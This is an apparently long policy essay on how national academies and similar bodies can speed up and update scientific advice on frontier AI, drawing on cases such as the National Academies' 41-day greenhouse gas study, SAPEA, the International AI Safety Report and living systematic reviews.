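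### Workshop proceedings

A workshop includes more people than a rapid consultation and doesn't require them to agree. On 20 and 21 April 2026, while the three authors were working on their paper, the National Academies' Forum on Cyber Resilience held the National Science Foundation's event on securing AI systems. The agenda from National Academies (2026) starts with a session called "Why Are We Here?", with one speaker on the need to shorten research cycles, and then moves to defining AI security. If a sponsor's experts still disagree about what a term covers, it is too early to ask them for joint findings.

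Speakers came from companies including Microsoft, Meta and Qualcomm. Conflict-of-interest rules make it hard to appoint people from AI companies to a study committee, but at a workshop everyone can hear their views and judge them knowing that they come from interested parties. This is an advantage for frontier AI, where companies know things about their newest systems that nobody else does. However, speakers may also use the workshop to promote their companies' products.

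The National Academies published a news summary on 11 May, 20 days after this event ended, naming the main topics and some of the speakers' organisations (National Academies, 2026). Formal proceedings take longer because someone has to write up the talks and outside experts have to review the text. The Academies' definition of proceedings sets no deadline, so a sponsor who needs them by a certain date should put that date in the agreement, and can ask for recordings or slides in the meantime.

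Some of the benefit reaches people without any publication. Hyrum Anderson of Security Superintelligence Labs spoke in the opening session and later reviewed the cybersecurity consultation. That paper also acknowledges a discussion at the forum's spring meeting. For officials, attending such an event in person may be more useful than reading about it months later.

Proceedings can still be valuable years later as evidence of what experts knew at the time. The National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity*, published in 2019, recorded a workshop on almost the same subject. In 2026 the three authors cited it to show that technical experts had long anticipated AI's effects on cybersecurity. But if experts discussed the danger at the Academies seven years earlier, the warning evidently didn't prepare society very well. A consensus study might have done no better,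 though proceedings are especially easy to ignore because they contain no recommendations.

Workshop proceedings are also easy to quote selectively. A workshop on frontier AI might include one speaker who considers open models a serious danger and another who considers them essential for defence, and a lobbyist could quote either from an official National Academies publication. The Academies state clearly that the opinions belong to the speakers, but people who quote the speakers rarely include that notice. Readers who see the phrase "the National Academies found" should check whether the source is a proceedings volume before relying on it.

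### Position papers

An academy that wants to recommend something quickly can convene a group of experts and publish a statement. The National Academy of Sciences did this with the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Sunnylands, a Californian retreat, and the resulting editorial on AI and scientific integrity appeared in the Academy's journal, PNAS, in May 2024. That was almost 18 months after ChatGPT's release, about as long as a short consensus study takes. A position paper may be quick to write, but somebody first has to decide that it is needed and bring the right people together.

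Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Marcia McNutt, who was president of the National Academy of Sciences, explained and defended the statement in a book chapter, Jamieson and McNutt, in *Safeguarding the Norms and Values of Science*. It sets out five principles for scientists who use AI:

1. Disclose the use of AI and give proper credit.
2. Verify content and analyses that AI produces.
3. Document data that AI generates.
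4. Pay attention to ethics and equity.
5. Keep monitoring AI's effects, with oversight and public involvement.

The first three principles have the advantage of not depending on how good AI is. A scientist needs to verify the work of a model that invents references, and still needs to verify the work of a much better model that makes rare but subtle errors, which may be harder. The fourth principle is so broad that a researcher could agree with it without changing how they work.

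Many organisations had already published similar principles. Jamieson and McNutt mention the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles, 2019 guidelines from a European Union expert group, and the Bletchley Declaration that governments signed in November 2023, all of which call for some form of human responsibility or control. They present this agreement as support for the statement, but it could equally be a reason to doubt that another statement was needed. The statement's contribution was to apply these principles to research, where a journal or university can enforce them.

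Enforcing a principle usually requires much more exact wording. For example, the journal *Science* requires authors to say whether they planned in advance how to handle unusual data points and whether they estimated the sample size they would need. An editor can check that quickly. Getting from a principle to such a rule can take ten years. The American Political Science Association told researchers in 2012 to make their data and methods open to evaluation, but did not spell out what this meant for commercial, confidential and social media data until 2022. Frontier AI will probably change beyond recognition in much less time than that.

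The statement seems to anticipate this problem, because it also proposes a Strategic Council on the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Science. The National Academies would set up the council, which would issue "regularly updated guidance" on how scientists should use AI. This is the most practical part of the statement. It is addressed to a specific institution, and the president of the academy that convened the group was in a good position to act on it. It also allows for the fact that a single document can't keep up with AI. But the council would only help if it had staff, money and a schedule, and a short statement can't guarantee any of these.

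The statement concerns how scientists use AI, and it is little help to a government that wants to know whether a frontier model is dangerous. Outside the academies, two well-known statements from 2023 addressed that question. In March, an open letter called for a six-month pause in AI development while laboratories and independent experts agreed on safety protocols, but the laboratories didn't pause. Two months later, many of the same people, now joined by the leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed a 22-word statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

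The second statement attracted those signatures partly because it committed nobody to anything specific. Academies face the same choice when they write position papers. A precise demand may lose half the signatories, but a general one may leave officials with nothing to carry out. The precise demand is usually the better choice for an academy, because governments already have plenty of general statements about AI.

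### Choosing a format

The ban on recommendations matters least when the question is narrow. It would take an essay to answer "How might AI shift the balance between defence and offence?", one of the questions in the 2026 task. Suppose the official who is considering a delay asked instead how much hospital software defenders could repair if companies held back a model like Mythos for three months. A few experts could give a range and explain their assumptions, and the official could decide without policy advice. This only works if relevant data exist. The mask consultation had an equally specific question and still ended without an answer, so staff should spend a day or two checking the evidence before they accept the job.

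When a sponsor can't yet write such a question, a workshop is the better first step. It should include people who disagree, and the organisers should ask each of them what evidence would change their mind. The sponsor could then use the answers to write the question for a rapid consultation. Running the two in sequence might take four or five months, still far less time than a full study. The sponsor should set the dates for both at the start.

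A position paper works best when an academy addresses an audience that already follows its guidance, such as scientists, universities and journals. AI companies have no such reason to comply. Academy leaders can still use a statement to support a measure a government is considering, but they should name the measure and say who should act.

None of these formats will help a government much if it wants to do something that powerful companies will fight, such as licensing frontier models. Three experts may well be right, but the companies' lawyers would point out that the Academies had ruled out policy advice. Workshop proceedings would give the companies quotations to support their side. For such a decision, the government needs a committee that has heard the objections and an institution that will stand behind the result.

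## Completing a full study in weeks or months

On 7 August 2025, the National Academies announced a consensus study of greenhouse gases, and they released it 41 days later, on 17 September. The study had a committee of 16 and 15 outside reviewers, and its conclusions were issued under the institution's name. A government that wants more than the opinion of three experts therefore doesn't always have to wait 18 months. But only some of the conditions that made this study so fast exist for frontier AI.

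### The greenhouse gas review

In 2009 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. This "endangerment finding" became the legal basis for federal limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles. On 29 July 2025 the EPA proposed to withdraw it, partly because it thought later developments had cast doubt on the science. The public had until 22 September to comment.

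The Academies adopted that deadline as their own. In her foreword to the National Academies' *Effects of Human-Caused Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2025), Marcia McNutt, then president of the National Academy of Sciences, noted that the Clean Air Act directs the EPA to draw on the Academy's findings. The EPA's own clean-air advisers couldn't help because their panel had been removed in January and the agency was still appointing a new one.

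The Academies secured funding for the study within days. James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, later obtained their internal emails. According to Comer (2026), McNutt asked on 31 July for support from Carol Cicerone, who had endowed a fund with her late husband, and Cicerone agreed the same day. A second endowment paid for the rest. A government contract might well have arrived only after the EPA had made its decision.

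The question was also narrow. The committee had to say whether evidence since 2009 had strengthened or weakened the EPA's original conclusions, how confident it was, and where scientists disagreed. It started from the EPA's 2009 technical document and focused on the topics in that document's executive summary. The National Academies left out whether the EPA had legal authority to regulate, how much new vehicles contribute to the problem, what regulation would cost, and how far people could adapt. The committee also made no recommendations.

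The committee could draw on existing assessments for most of the science. The Academies had first reported on carbon dioxide and climate in 1979, and large teams had published assessments since then. More than 200 people and organisations answered a public request for information and pointed the committee to over 600 papers. Eight staff members worked on the study, compared with three for the future-of-work report.

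| Stage | What happened in 2025 | Compared with a normal study |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Cicerone agreed on 31 July | Days instead of months |
| Question | The Academies wrote it themselves | No negotiation with a sponsor |
| Committee | Provisional members named on 20 August | Much faster, 13 days after the launch |
| Public comment on members | Open until 11 September | Full length, but during the writing |
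| Evidence | Written submissions, and closed online meetings on 20 and 25–26 August | No open sessions in person |
| Outside review | 15 reviewers and two overseers | Kept, but necessarily very short |
| Release | 17 September | Five days before the EPA's deadline |

The committee therefore had four weeks from the announcement of its members to the release. It wrote about 70 pages and concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate and that the evidence for it was now stronger.

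### Objections to the speed

Three weeks before the report came out, Daren Bakst of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours less regulation, made the best procedural objection in a comment to the Academies (Competitive Enterprise Institute, 2025). He pointed out that the public could object to committee members until 11 September. The Academies would then have to consider the objections, and the committee would have to write the report and get it through review. Bakst called this impossible by 22 September. The deadline could be met only if someone had started writing before the committee existed, or if provisional members who might later be removed were writing the report. In the second case, a removed member would still have influenced the text, and a replacement would arrive too late to influence it.

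The release date shows that Bakst was right about the order of events. Comments on the members closed six days before publication, so provisional members must have done most of the work. The rules let a committee meet before its membership is final, but this committee had less than a week after comments closed to make up for losing a member, instead of the usual year or more. The comments could therefore have had very little effect on most of the study.

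Review must have suffered too. Fifteen reviewers can read 70 pages in a few days, but a committee that gets their comments about a week before publication can correct mistakes much more easily than it can rethink an argument.

The haste also limited what the report covered. The committee admitted that a full review of the effects on public welfare was "not feasible in this short report". It did not cite the Energy Department report that the EPA had relied on for its doubts about the science, because that report was still a draft. Excluding drafts was defensible, but it meant that the Academies never directly answered the main opposing document. Other scientists, led by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, critiqued it line by line with more than 85 contributors, according to Zhang (2025), in *National Academies Report Affirms Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding*.

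Comer made a different complaint about speed when he opened his inquiry on 3 September 2025. He argued that such a short timeline for 16 years of evidence suggested a predetermined result (the House Oversight Committee's *Comer Investigates the National Academy of Sciences for Undermining the EPA* (2025)). That is possible, but a committee would also finish quickly if the evidence was strong and others had already assembled it. Inside Climate News' *Fossil-Fuel Funded GOP Leaders Claim a Renowned Scientific Institution Has ‘Potential Conflicts* noted that the conclusions matched those of the major climate assessments. A slower committee would therefore very probably have reached them too.

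### Objections that a slower study would also have faced

Much of the criticism had little to do with the timetable. Comer and Bakst objected that no government agency had asked for the study. Inside Climate News' *National Academies Will Review Endangerment Finding Science* called the self-funding a departure from usual practice and contrasted it with a 2001 climate review that the Bush administration had requested. The Academies could reply that the EPA had invited comments from everyone and that the law mentions the Academy by name. Speakers at the release said the endowments kept the project independent. They did keep it independent of the government, but McNutt had asked a living donor to approve the spending. An academy that expects a political fight would do better to use money that needs no donor's consent.

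The emails are Comer's strongest evidence of bias. McNutt told Cicerone that the EPA had relied on "a very biased report from a handful of climate deniers". Cicerone described the purpose as a report on "the continuing need for CO2 reduction", which sounds more like a conclusion than a question. Staff listed the courts and Congress among the intended audiences and emailed donors about the study within a day of its launch. McNutt did not sit on the committee, so her opinion doesn't prove that its members had made up their minds, but it does make the study harder to present as a neutral check.

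Comer's letter of August 2026 also accuses the Academies of announcing in advance that the evidence was "beyond scientific dispute", but his footnote does not support this. It cites the press release of 17 September 2025, when the committee had already finished. The August 2025 announcement, *National Academies Launch Fast-Track Review of Latest Evidence* (Lowry, 2025), does not contain the phrase.

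The argument about the members is more evenly balanced. Staff had promised to avoid people whose strong public positions could look politically driven, and Comer found that many members had made public statements that agreed with the eventual conclusions. One member, Susan Anenberg, had signed a brief in a Supreme Court case about the EPA's powers, which the National Academies disclosed in her biography. But the two members whose conflicts of interest the National Academies declared unavoidable had a financial reason to prefer the opposite conclusion, because Arthur Lee held stock in Chevron and John Wall held stock in Chevron, Shell and the engine maker Cummins. The reviewers included Tim Gallaudet, who had led the government's ocean and atmosphere agency in the first Trump administration.

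Comer also found that the Academies had kept the climate scientist Inez Fung off the committee because of possible bias and then used her as a reviewer. Reviewers don't decide what a report concludes, and she was one of 15, so her role probably made little difference. Still, critics were bound to notice, and the Academies could easily have picked someone else.

McNutt compared the committee with the five people who wrote the Energy Department report, all chosen by the energy secretary alone, and called the charge of bias "a little ludicrous" in that light (Harvey and Waldman, 2025, *National Academies backstops endangerment finding, risking feud with Trump*). On the day the Academies released their report, a federal judge rebuked the department for preparing its own in secret. The comparison shows that the Academies' process was much better than the department's, but it doesn't show that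 the process was good enough.

Bakst also objected that the committee was answering a legal question because its task borrowed the wording of the Clean Air Act. This objection is fairly weak, since the Supreme Court described the endangerment decision as a "scientific judgment" in 2007, according to *Eliminating the Foundation* (Kranz, Jenks and Dewey, 2026).

Neither critic identified a finding that was wrong because the study was rushed. Bakst wrote before the report existed, but Comer had almost a year and nearly 1,500 pages of internal documents. The dispute has still taken up a lot of the Academies' time and lost them a lot of goodwill. The House Science Committee opened its own inquiry in April 2026, complaining of a "markedly compressed timeline", according to E&E News' *House Republicans target National Academies climate report*. By late August the Academies were still refusing to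 hand over the minutes of the closed meetings, and Comer was threatening to compel them to do so.

### What the EPA decided

The EPA withdrew the endangerment finding anyway. Its final rule appeared on 18 February 2026 and took effect on 20 April, according to GAO's *Environmental Protection Agency* (2026). The agency justified the withdrawal in *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) by saying that the Clean Air Act does not let it set vehicle standards in response to global climate change.

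The agency did drop its alternative rationale based on science, as Kranz and colleagues explain, and it no longer cited the Energy Department report. The Academies' study may have contributed to this. E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA’s big climate rollback* called it the most powerful critique the agency received, and Eos' *Public Speaks Out Against EPA Plan to Rescind Endangerment Finding* summarised January press accounts of White House officials doubting that the scientific analysis would survive in court. But the proposal had rested mainly on legal arguments from the start, and the Energy Department report was in trouble in court, so nobody can say how much the Academies' work mattered.

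Kranz and colleagues also argue that the final rule still depends on the scientific claim that emissions from new American vehicles are too small to matter. The Academies' committee had left that subject out because it lacked information about future technology and regulation. The narrow question made it possible to finish the study in 41 days, but it also let the EPA shift to an argument the study didn't cover. A sponsor who narrows a question for speed should first ask what the other side would argue if it lost on that question.

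### Nine months in Europe

European academies have completed a study on AI itself fairly quickly. SAPEA (Science Advice for Policy by European Academies), a consortium of academy networks, reviews evidence for the European Commission. In July 2023 the Commission asked how it could speed up the responsible use of AI in science. SAPEA's *Successful and timely uptake of artificial intelligence in science in the EU* (2024) came out on 15 April, nine months after the request and about six months after the working group first met in October.

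A standing arrangement saved most of the time before that meeting. SAPEA had belonged to the Commission's advice system since 2016, and its funding at the time ran from May 2022 to December 2024, according to Academia Europaea's *Work continues for science advice consortium* (2022). That funding had been in place for 14 months when the request arrived. If SAPEA had needed a new contract, and it had taken as long as contracts with US agencies often do, SAPEA would have signed it between January and April 2024, around the time it was finishing the report.

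Permanent staff also helped. A team at Cardiff University ran its first literature search on 19 July, 40 days before the selection committee met to choose the experts. SAPEA could also ask its member academies for candidates, and it received 172 nominations. One of the two co-chairs left in early September and was replaced within two weeks.

SAPEA only reviewed the evidence. The Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, which has seven members, wrote the recommendations separately in *Successful and timely uptake of Artificial Intelligence in science in the EU* (2024). That document is dated 27 March, two days after SAPEA was due to hand over its review, so the advisers must have been working from drafts. They had attended workshops with the academies' experts and considered evidence up to March 2024. The Commission also received another report on the future of AI in science at the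 end of 2023, halfway through the project.

The US Academies forbid this kind of early sharing. The European arrangement carries some risk that the sponsor will interfere, since Commission staff sat in on the workshops, but it gives officials who have to act early information they can use. This is probably a good trade for frontier AI, as long as the academies keep control of their own text.

SAPEA also saved time by doing less. The final working group had six members, and four people reviewed the draft. For the chapter on policy, the literature team synthesised only the abstracts of the papers it found. Nobody systematically checked who had sponsored the research, a more serious omission for AI than for most subjects because companies fund so much AI research. The Commission assumed in its question that science should take up AI faster, and the working group had little room to disagree.

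The two cases differ in how often an academy could repeat them. SAPEA published five reviews between May 2022 and the end of 2024, according to CORDIS's *Science Advice for Policy by European Academies*, the European Union's record of the project. The greenhouse gas study depended on an emergency effort by staff while their institution's leaders were warning that they might lay off about 250 of its 1,100 employees.

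### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

| Condition | Greenhouse gases | AI in science | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money in place | Yes | Yes | Possible |
| Narrow question | Yes | Partly | Possible |
| Earlier reports to update | Many | Some | Some, but they age quickly |
| Mature research | Yes | In some fields | Mainly on institutions |
| Broad agreement among experts | Yes | On some points | On few important points |
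| Evidence open to outsiders | Nearly all | Much of it | Companies hold a lot |

An academy and its sponsor can arrange the first two conditions but can do little about the others, so a 41-day consensus study of what the newest AI systems can do, or how dangerous they are, would be a mistake. The greenhouse gas committee mostly had to confirm an answer that specialists had tested for decades. A frontier AI committee would have to settle unresolved disputes, and in four weeks it would probably either agree on something vague or adopt the opinion of its most confident members.

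A short deadline is harder to meet when companies hold the evidence. SAPEA found that industry had overtaken universities in building the most important AI systems, and that academics often lacked the data and computing power to assess them. A committee that needs evidence from a company has to negotiate for it, and a company that dislikes the study can wait until the deadline has passed.

The conditions look much better for questions about institutions. One such question is which failures of AI agents companies should have to report to the government, and how soon. Aviation, medicine and cybersecurity have long experience with reporting rules, and most of the evidence is public. Experts who disagree about the danger from future systems may still agree on what an incident report should contain. Most of the reasoning will still apply when new models come out, though the examples will change.

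The form of the greenhouse gas task is also worth copying. A sponsor could choose a dated baseline, such as the International AI Safety Report 2026, and ask which of its conclusions newer evidence has strengthened or weakened. The committee would then skip the background and spend its time on what had changed. The sponsor should also require the committee to state its confidence and explain any disagreement, which is quicker and more honest than arguing until everyone accepts the same wording.

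### A six-month plan

The schedule below would suit the question about incident reporting. It assumes the money is in place and the Academies have approved the task, as they could under a standing contract. The dates are proposed, not taken from a real study.

| Date in 2027 | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 January | Staff begin the literature search, look for committee members and recruit reviewers |
| 25 January | The Academies name ten provisional members and open 20 days of public comment |
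| 19 February | Membership becomes final, and drafting may begin |
| 22 February–26 March | Public hearings online, with written evidence |
| 30 April | The full draft goes to eight reviewers |
| 21 May | Reviewers return their comments |
| 11 June | Evidence cut-off |
| 25 June | The Academies approve the final text |
| 1 July | Release |

The committee would write nothing before 19 February. This meets Bakst's objection with a delay of less than four weeks, which staff can spend collecting evidence. The hearings would be open, so critics could see what the committee heard. Staff could find ten people without serious conflicts of interest in three weeks only if they had a list of experts they had already checked. If the public raises a good objection to a member, the Academies should accept a delay.

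Meetings need not slow the study. Two hours a week from 22 February to mid-June would give the committee about 34 hours together, roughly 50 percent more than the future-of-work committee scheduled in 15 months. Members would have to agree to this before they were appointed, and some of the best-known candidates would refuse. The study would also need about as many staff as the greenhouse gas review.

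The cut-off comes unusually late, six weeks after the draft goes to reviewers. To make this safe, the committee would put everything about particular AI systems into one short chapter and keep it open until 11 June. Two of the reviewers would agree in advance to read the changes within a week. The other chapters would close after the committee had answered the reviewers, and their conclusions should not depend on how well any one model performs. If a new system undermined a conclusion in June, the committee would remove that conclusion and explain why, because a hurried replacement would get almost no review.

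The newest evidence would then be 20 days old at release, about as fresh as in the cybersecurity consultation of June 2026.

Something will probably go wrong in a schedule this tight. The sponsor and the committee should decide in January which parts of the question they would drop first. They could drop the comparison with medicine, or the section on how other countries handle reporting, and still answer the main question. They should not shorten the review to keep those parts.

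## Keeping advice current after publication

A committee that followed the six-month plan would publish on 1 July 2027 with evidence 20 days old. Officials would still be using its report in 2028 and 2029, so the benefit of writing quickly would be brief. The alternative is to publish the report once and then revise it.

Under their own rules, the National Academies don't revise past reports, so an update has to come out as a separate document. The future-of-work committee asked the government to track AI's effects almost as they happen, but its own report will stay as it was in 2024. The rule makes sense because the members agreed to specific wording, which staff shouldn't change after the committee has disbanded. It still allows the Academies to publish a dated supplement and link to it from the original report's web page.

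### Four ways to revise

The simplest option is a dated addendum, a short note that leaves the main text alone. The first International AI Safety Report, a survey of the science for governments, needed one before it was published. Gilbert + Tobin's *Final report of the IPCC of AI* notes that OpenAI's o3 model appeared between the report's completion in December 2024 and its publication in January 2025. Knott's *2025 AI Safety Report* points out that the report's chair added a last-minute "Chair's update" about the model. The chair wrote that o3 had beaten "any previous model" on several tests of programming and reasoning, as quoted in TechRepublic's *U.K.'s International AI Safety Report Highlights Rapid AI Progress*. An addendum takes days, but readers have to work out for themselves which of the older chapters it affects.

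A scheduled update revises the text on fixed dates. Singapore hosted a meeting on research priorities for AI safety in April 2025 and another in May 2026. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) revises the 2025 report to cover the spread of AI agents and the growth of misuse. Fixed dates are easy to budget for, but a yearly update can come 11 months after a major change.

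A standing committee keeps the experts in place, so nobody has to recruit them again when something happens. A living report goes further, with regular searches for new evidence and revisions to the text when that evidence meets a test the authors set in advance.

The entries below are judgements about what each option would demand of an academy.

| Option | Work after release | Who could pay once the sponsor's contract ends |
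|---|---|---|
| Dated addendum | A few days of writing and a quick review, when needed | The academy, from its own funds |
| Scheduled update | Weeks or months of writing and review, on known dates | The original sponsor, if the contract includes it |
| Standing committee | Permanent staff, regular meetings and repeated conflict checks | An endowment, or several agencies together |
| Living report | Regular searches, plus a revision whenever the evidence requires it | An endowment or a grant lasting several years |

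Funding for updates is usually the weak point, because a sponsor's obligations normally end when the report is delivered. If the sponsor waits until the report looks old to order an update, the contract alone could take six to nine months. The sponsor should buy the first two updates along with the report and hold back part of the payment until they arrive.

### The International AI Safety Report

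The best-documented attempt to keep advice on frontier AI current comes from outside the academies. After the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead an international report on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. More than 100 experts contribute to it, but national academies have only a small part. The Royal Society and the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences helped review the 2026 edition.

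| Date | Publication |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Interim report |
| 29 January 2025 | First full report |
| 15 October 2025 | First Key Update, on capabilities and what they mean for risks |
| 25 November 2025 | Second Key Update, on safeguards and risk management |
| 3 February 2026 | Second full report |

The exact dates come from the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) and PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) and *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025, last revised 1 June 2026) reports two key updates since the first full report.

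*First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) explained that AI was moving "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace", with significant changes in months or even weeks. In an essay published the same day, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, the chair and the two lead writers (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) observed that people quickly come to treat startling new abilities as normal, which makes it hard to judge how fast AI is improving. A series of dated updates helps because it records what experts thought at each point.

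The timing was less helpful than the explanation suggests. No key update appeared in the first eight and a half months after the January 2025 report, so an official who needed current evidence that summer still had to use a text from the previous December. Two updates then came out within six weeks, shortly before the next full edition. The same lead writers worked on both updates and the 2026 report, so the updates were probably also groundwork for that report.

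#### Agreement and review

A consensus study needs every committee member to sign off, but this report doesn't. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set the rules for the first report: the chair consults a panel of experts nominated by governments and tries to reach consensus. If that fails, the chair decides, and panel members who still disagree can have their views noted in a footnote or appendix. One dissenting member therefore can't hold up publication. The drawback is that the report commits nobody but the chair, and according to the 2026 edition, it doesn't necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor or supporting government. None of the editions or updates makes policy recommendations, which also removes many potential disagreements.

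Outside specialists read early drafts of the full edition. A combined draft then goes to the government nominees, a group of senior advisers, and representatives of industry and civil society. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists as reviewers 30 civil society organisations and 18 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

The key updates used the same panel for technical feedback, but their acknowledgements are much shorter. The first update lists five outside experts who commented, and *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) lists three. More people may have been involved, since the Australian department also names four Australian organisations as contributors. Still, the lighter review seems reasonable for a short document that reports new evidence without changing the main framework.

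*UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a proposal from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, would make such differences explicit. It recommends that the UN's scientific panel on AI publish its twice-yearly and urgent reports as preliminary drafts as soon as a working group approves them. The drafts would become final after consultation with a larger expert committee. Only the annual report would go to a political council, which could add dissenting footnotes and change the wording by a two-thirds vote. An academy could copy the staged approval without the political council. Journalists would often quote the drafts as if they were final, but getting the evidence months earlier may justify that risk.

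#### What the updates changed

The clearest revision concerned how long AI agents could work on their own. The First Key Update reported that the leading agents' time horizon had risen from 18 minutes to more than two hours in a year. The best models also solved over 60% of a set of real software problems, up from about 40% in late 2024.

Earlier gains had come mostly from building larger models, but newer gains came mainly from training models to reason step by step and giving them more computing power when they answer. A regulator who uses the amount of computing power spent on training to decide which models to supervise would need to know this, because a model can now improve a great deal without a larger training run.

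According to the update, many people had started using AI at work, but the headline figures for jobs and wages had changed little. Reporting what hasn't changed is useful too, since a reader who sees test scores rise sharply might assume that everything else in the old report is wrong.

The series also shows how updates can confuse people. The update gave a figure of over two hours for the length of tasks agents could complete. Less than four months later, according to the 2026 edition, agents could complete some tasks of about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. AI had not got worse; the lower figure covers tasks that agents complete "reliably", and the higher one covers tasks on which they fail half the time. Anyone running such a series should pick a few measures at the start and report them the same way in every version, even when better ones become available.

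The British government still provides the secretariat, through its AI Security Institute, and has promised to do so until the participating countries agree on a long-term host. This avoids a new contract for every update but leaves the project dependent on one government's budget. A regularly updated report also needs a permanent web address. This one has moved to its own website, and the old government page now carries a notice that the publication "was withdrawn", which a hurried visitor could easily mistake for a retraction.

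### How medicine keeps reviews alive

Medical researchers have more experience with continuous updating. *Methods of conduct and reporting of living systematic reviews* defines a living review as one whose authors continually add relevant new evidence as it becomes available. *Living systematic reviews in rehabilitation science can improve evidence-based healthcare* reports that researchers update only a minority of ordinary reviews.

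A team producing a living review first publishes a complete review, then repeats the same search at fixed intervals. Each time, it selects the studies that qualify, extracts their results and decides whether to publish a new version. *Optimizing process and methods for a living systematic review* (Butler, Hartmann-Boyce and colleagues, 2024) describes a Cochrane team that searched every month. The team completed 30 searches and published three full updates. Most of the work therefore goes into checking, which readers never see and sponsors may be reluctant to fund.

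A team that rewrites its review for every new study will soon run out of time, so it needs a rule for when to update. *Trace amine-associated receptor 1 (TAAR1) agonists for psychosis*, the protocol for a review of a group of drugs, has a sensible rule. Every three months, the authors check whether new evidence would make a substantial difference, for example by changing the direction, size or precision of an estimated effect. If not, they leave the review alone and work on others. The word "substantial" leaves them some discretion, but they have said what kind of change they are looking for.

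Other protocols deal with staffing. *Myokines as mediators of exercise-induced cognitive changes in older adults* schedules searches every six months for at least five years, names the person in charge, and explains how authors who leave will be replaced. The updates will stop if the main uncertainty is resolved or the field slows down. An academy committee of unpaid volunteers would also need to agree in advance how to replace members, because some will lose interest or change jobs.

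#### Whether teams keep it up

Living reviews are meant to be updated as new evidence appears, but often they aren't. *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews* followed 25 reviews that Cochrane teams had described as living. Thirteen were never updated, eight were updated once, and only four were updated more than once. In June 2023, 20 of the 25 were still labelled as living, so at least eight of those must never have been updated. Most teams had stated what would trigger an update, but only six had said when they would stop treating the review as living.

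These numbers make the teams look slightly worse than they were. Nine of the reviews first appeared in 2022 or 2023, which left little time for updates, and on some questions there may have been no new evidence worth adding. But these were experienced reviewers working on the most urgent medical subject in decades, with support from an established publisher. An academy that starts a living report on AI should expect keeping it current to be at least as hard.

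Keeping advice current is difficult partly because publishers organise their work around finished texts. For *Feasibility and acceptability of living systematic reviews*, Millard, Synnot and colleagues (2019) studied six pilot reviews and interviewed 27 of the people involved. They note that living reviews require changes to writing and editing, and cause technical problems for publishers. The National Academies would face the same problem with outside review, which they designed for a single complete draft.

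Duplication is another risk. Heron, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *How to update a living systematic review and keep it alive*, counted 97 living reviews on COVID-19 by November 2022, and many of those teams must have been reading the same studies. An academy can avoid this for frontier AI by relying on the International AI Safety Report to find new research. It could promise to check its own conclusions within a month of each new edition or key update of the report. That would take a few experts several days, and the academy could probably afford it without a sponsor.

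*Methods of conduct and reporting of living systematic reviews* treats a review as no longer living once three times the planned interval has passed without an update. By that standard, if an academy promised updates every six months but published none, its report would no longer count as living after 18 months, when the academy could already have finished a new study.

### The standing committee on AI in science

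In September 2026 the National Academies were still forming a standing committee on how AI is changing research. According to their *Standing Committee on Use of AI in Science*, the committee will explore how AI challenges the norms and rules that make research trustworthy. It will hold public sessions on research integrity and reproducibility, transparency and trustworthiness, authorship and accountability, and peer review. The questions include who should get credit when an AI system contributes to a result, and how much scientists should disclose about their use of AI.

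The committee resembles the Strategic Council that the 2024 PNAS statement proposed, since both deal with the responsible use of AI in science. But the National Academies' description doesn't mention the council or the statement, so there is no documented link. An important difference is that the council was supposed to issue regularly updated guidance, whereas the committee's task includes no schedule for updates. Until the Academies explain any connection, it is safer to treat the committee as a separate project on the same subject.

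The Academies will choose a small group of experts, rather than the committee, to write the main publications. These will be issue papers that draw partly on the public sessions. They may describe challenges, highlight good practice and set out implications for universities, publishers, funders and governments, but recommendations aren't part of the task.

A standing committee's task and the format it uses determine what it may publish. Its public meetings can lead to proceedings, and its members can write rapid expert consultations, as the standing committee on infectious diseases did in 2020. A committee doesn't gain the right to speak for the Academies by existing for years. If it concludes that the government should change a law, the Academies still need a consensus study before they can recommend the change.

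The committee can still save time by preparing for that study. After a year of public sessions, its members would know which questions there is enough evidence to answer and which experts to ask, and the Academies would have up-to-date conflict disclosures for at least some candidates.

The new committee runs on internal funding, which is easy to cut, and the Academies have been short of money. A standing committee on frontier AI would be more stable if several sponsors each paid a modest yearly amount, because it could then survive losing one.

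### Drafting a report that can be revised

A committee can make its report much easier to update even if nobody has yet agreed to pay for updates. Three habits do most of the work:

1. State the evidence cut-off, chapter by chapter if the dates differ.
2. Keep findings that should last apart from findings about particular AI systems.
3. Name the evidence that would change each important conclusion.

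Take a claim from the 2026 International AI Safety Report. TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* quotes it as saying that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without people. The sentence was a fair summary of the research, but on its own it has no date, and "cannot" makes it sound permanent. A committee could write this instead, with its own dates and thresholds in place of the invented ones here:

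In tests published by 30 November 2025, AI agents working alone often failed to complete long cyberattacks. They ran irrelevant commands, lost track of their progress and could not recover from simple errors. Newer systems may do better, since the length of cyber task that models can complete has been doubling about every eight months. This finding would change if an agent completed a full attack on a realistic network in at least half of its attempts in an independent test, or if an agent were confirmed to have carried out an attack without human direction. Even if it changes, organisations should still repair known flaws faster, because AI already helps attackers find targets and write harmful code, whether or not a person directs the attack.

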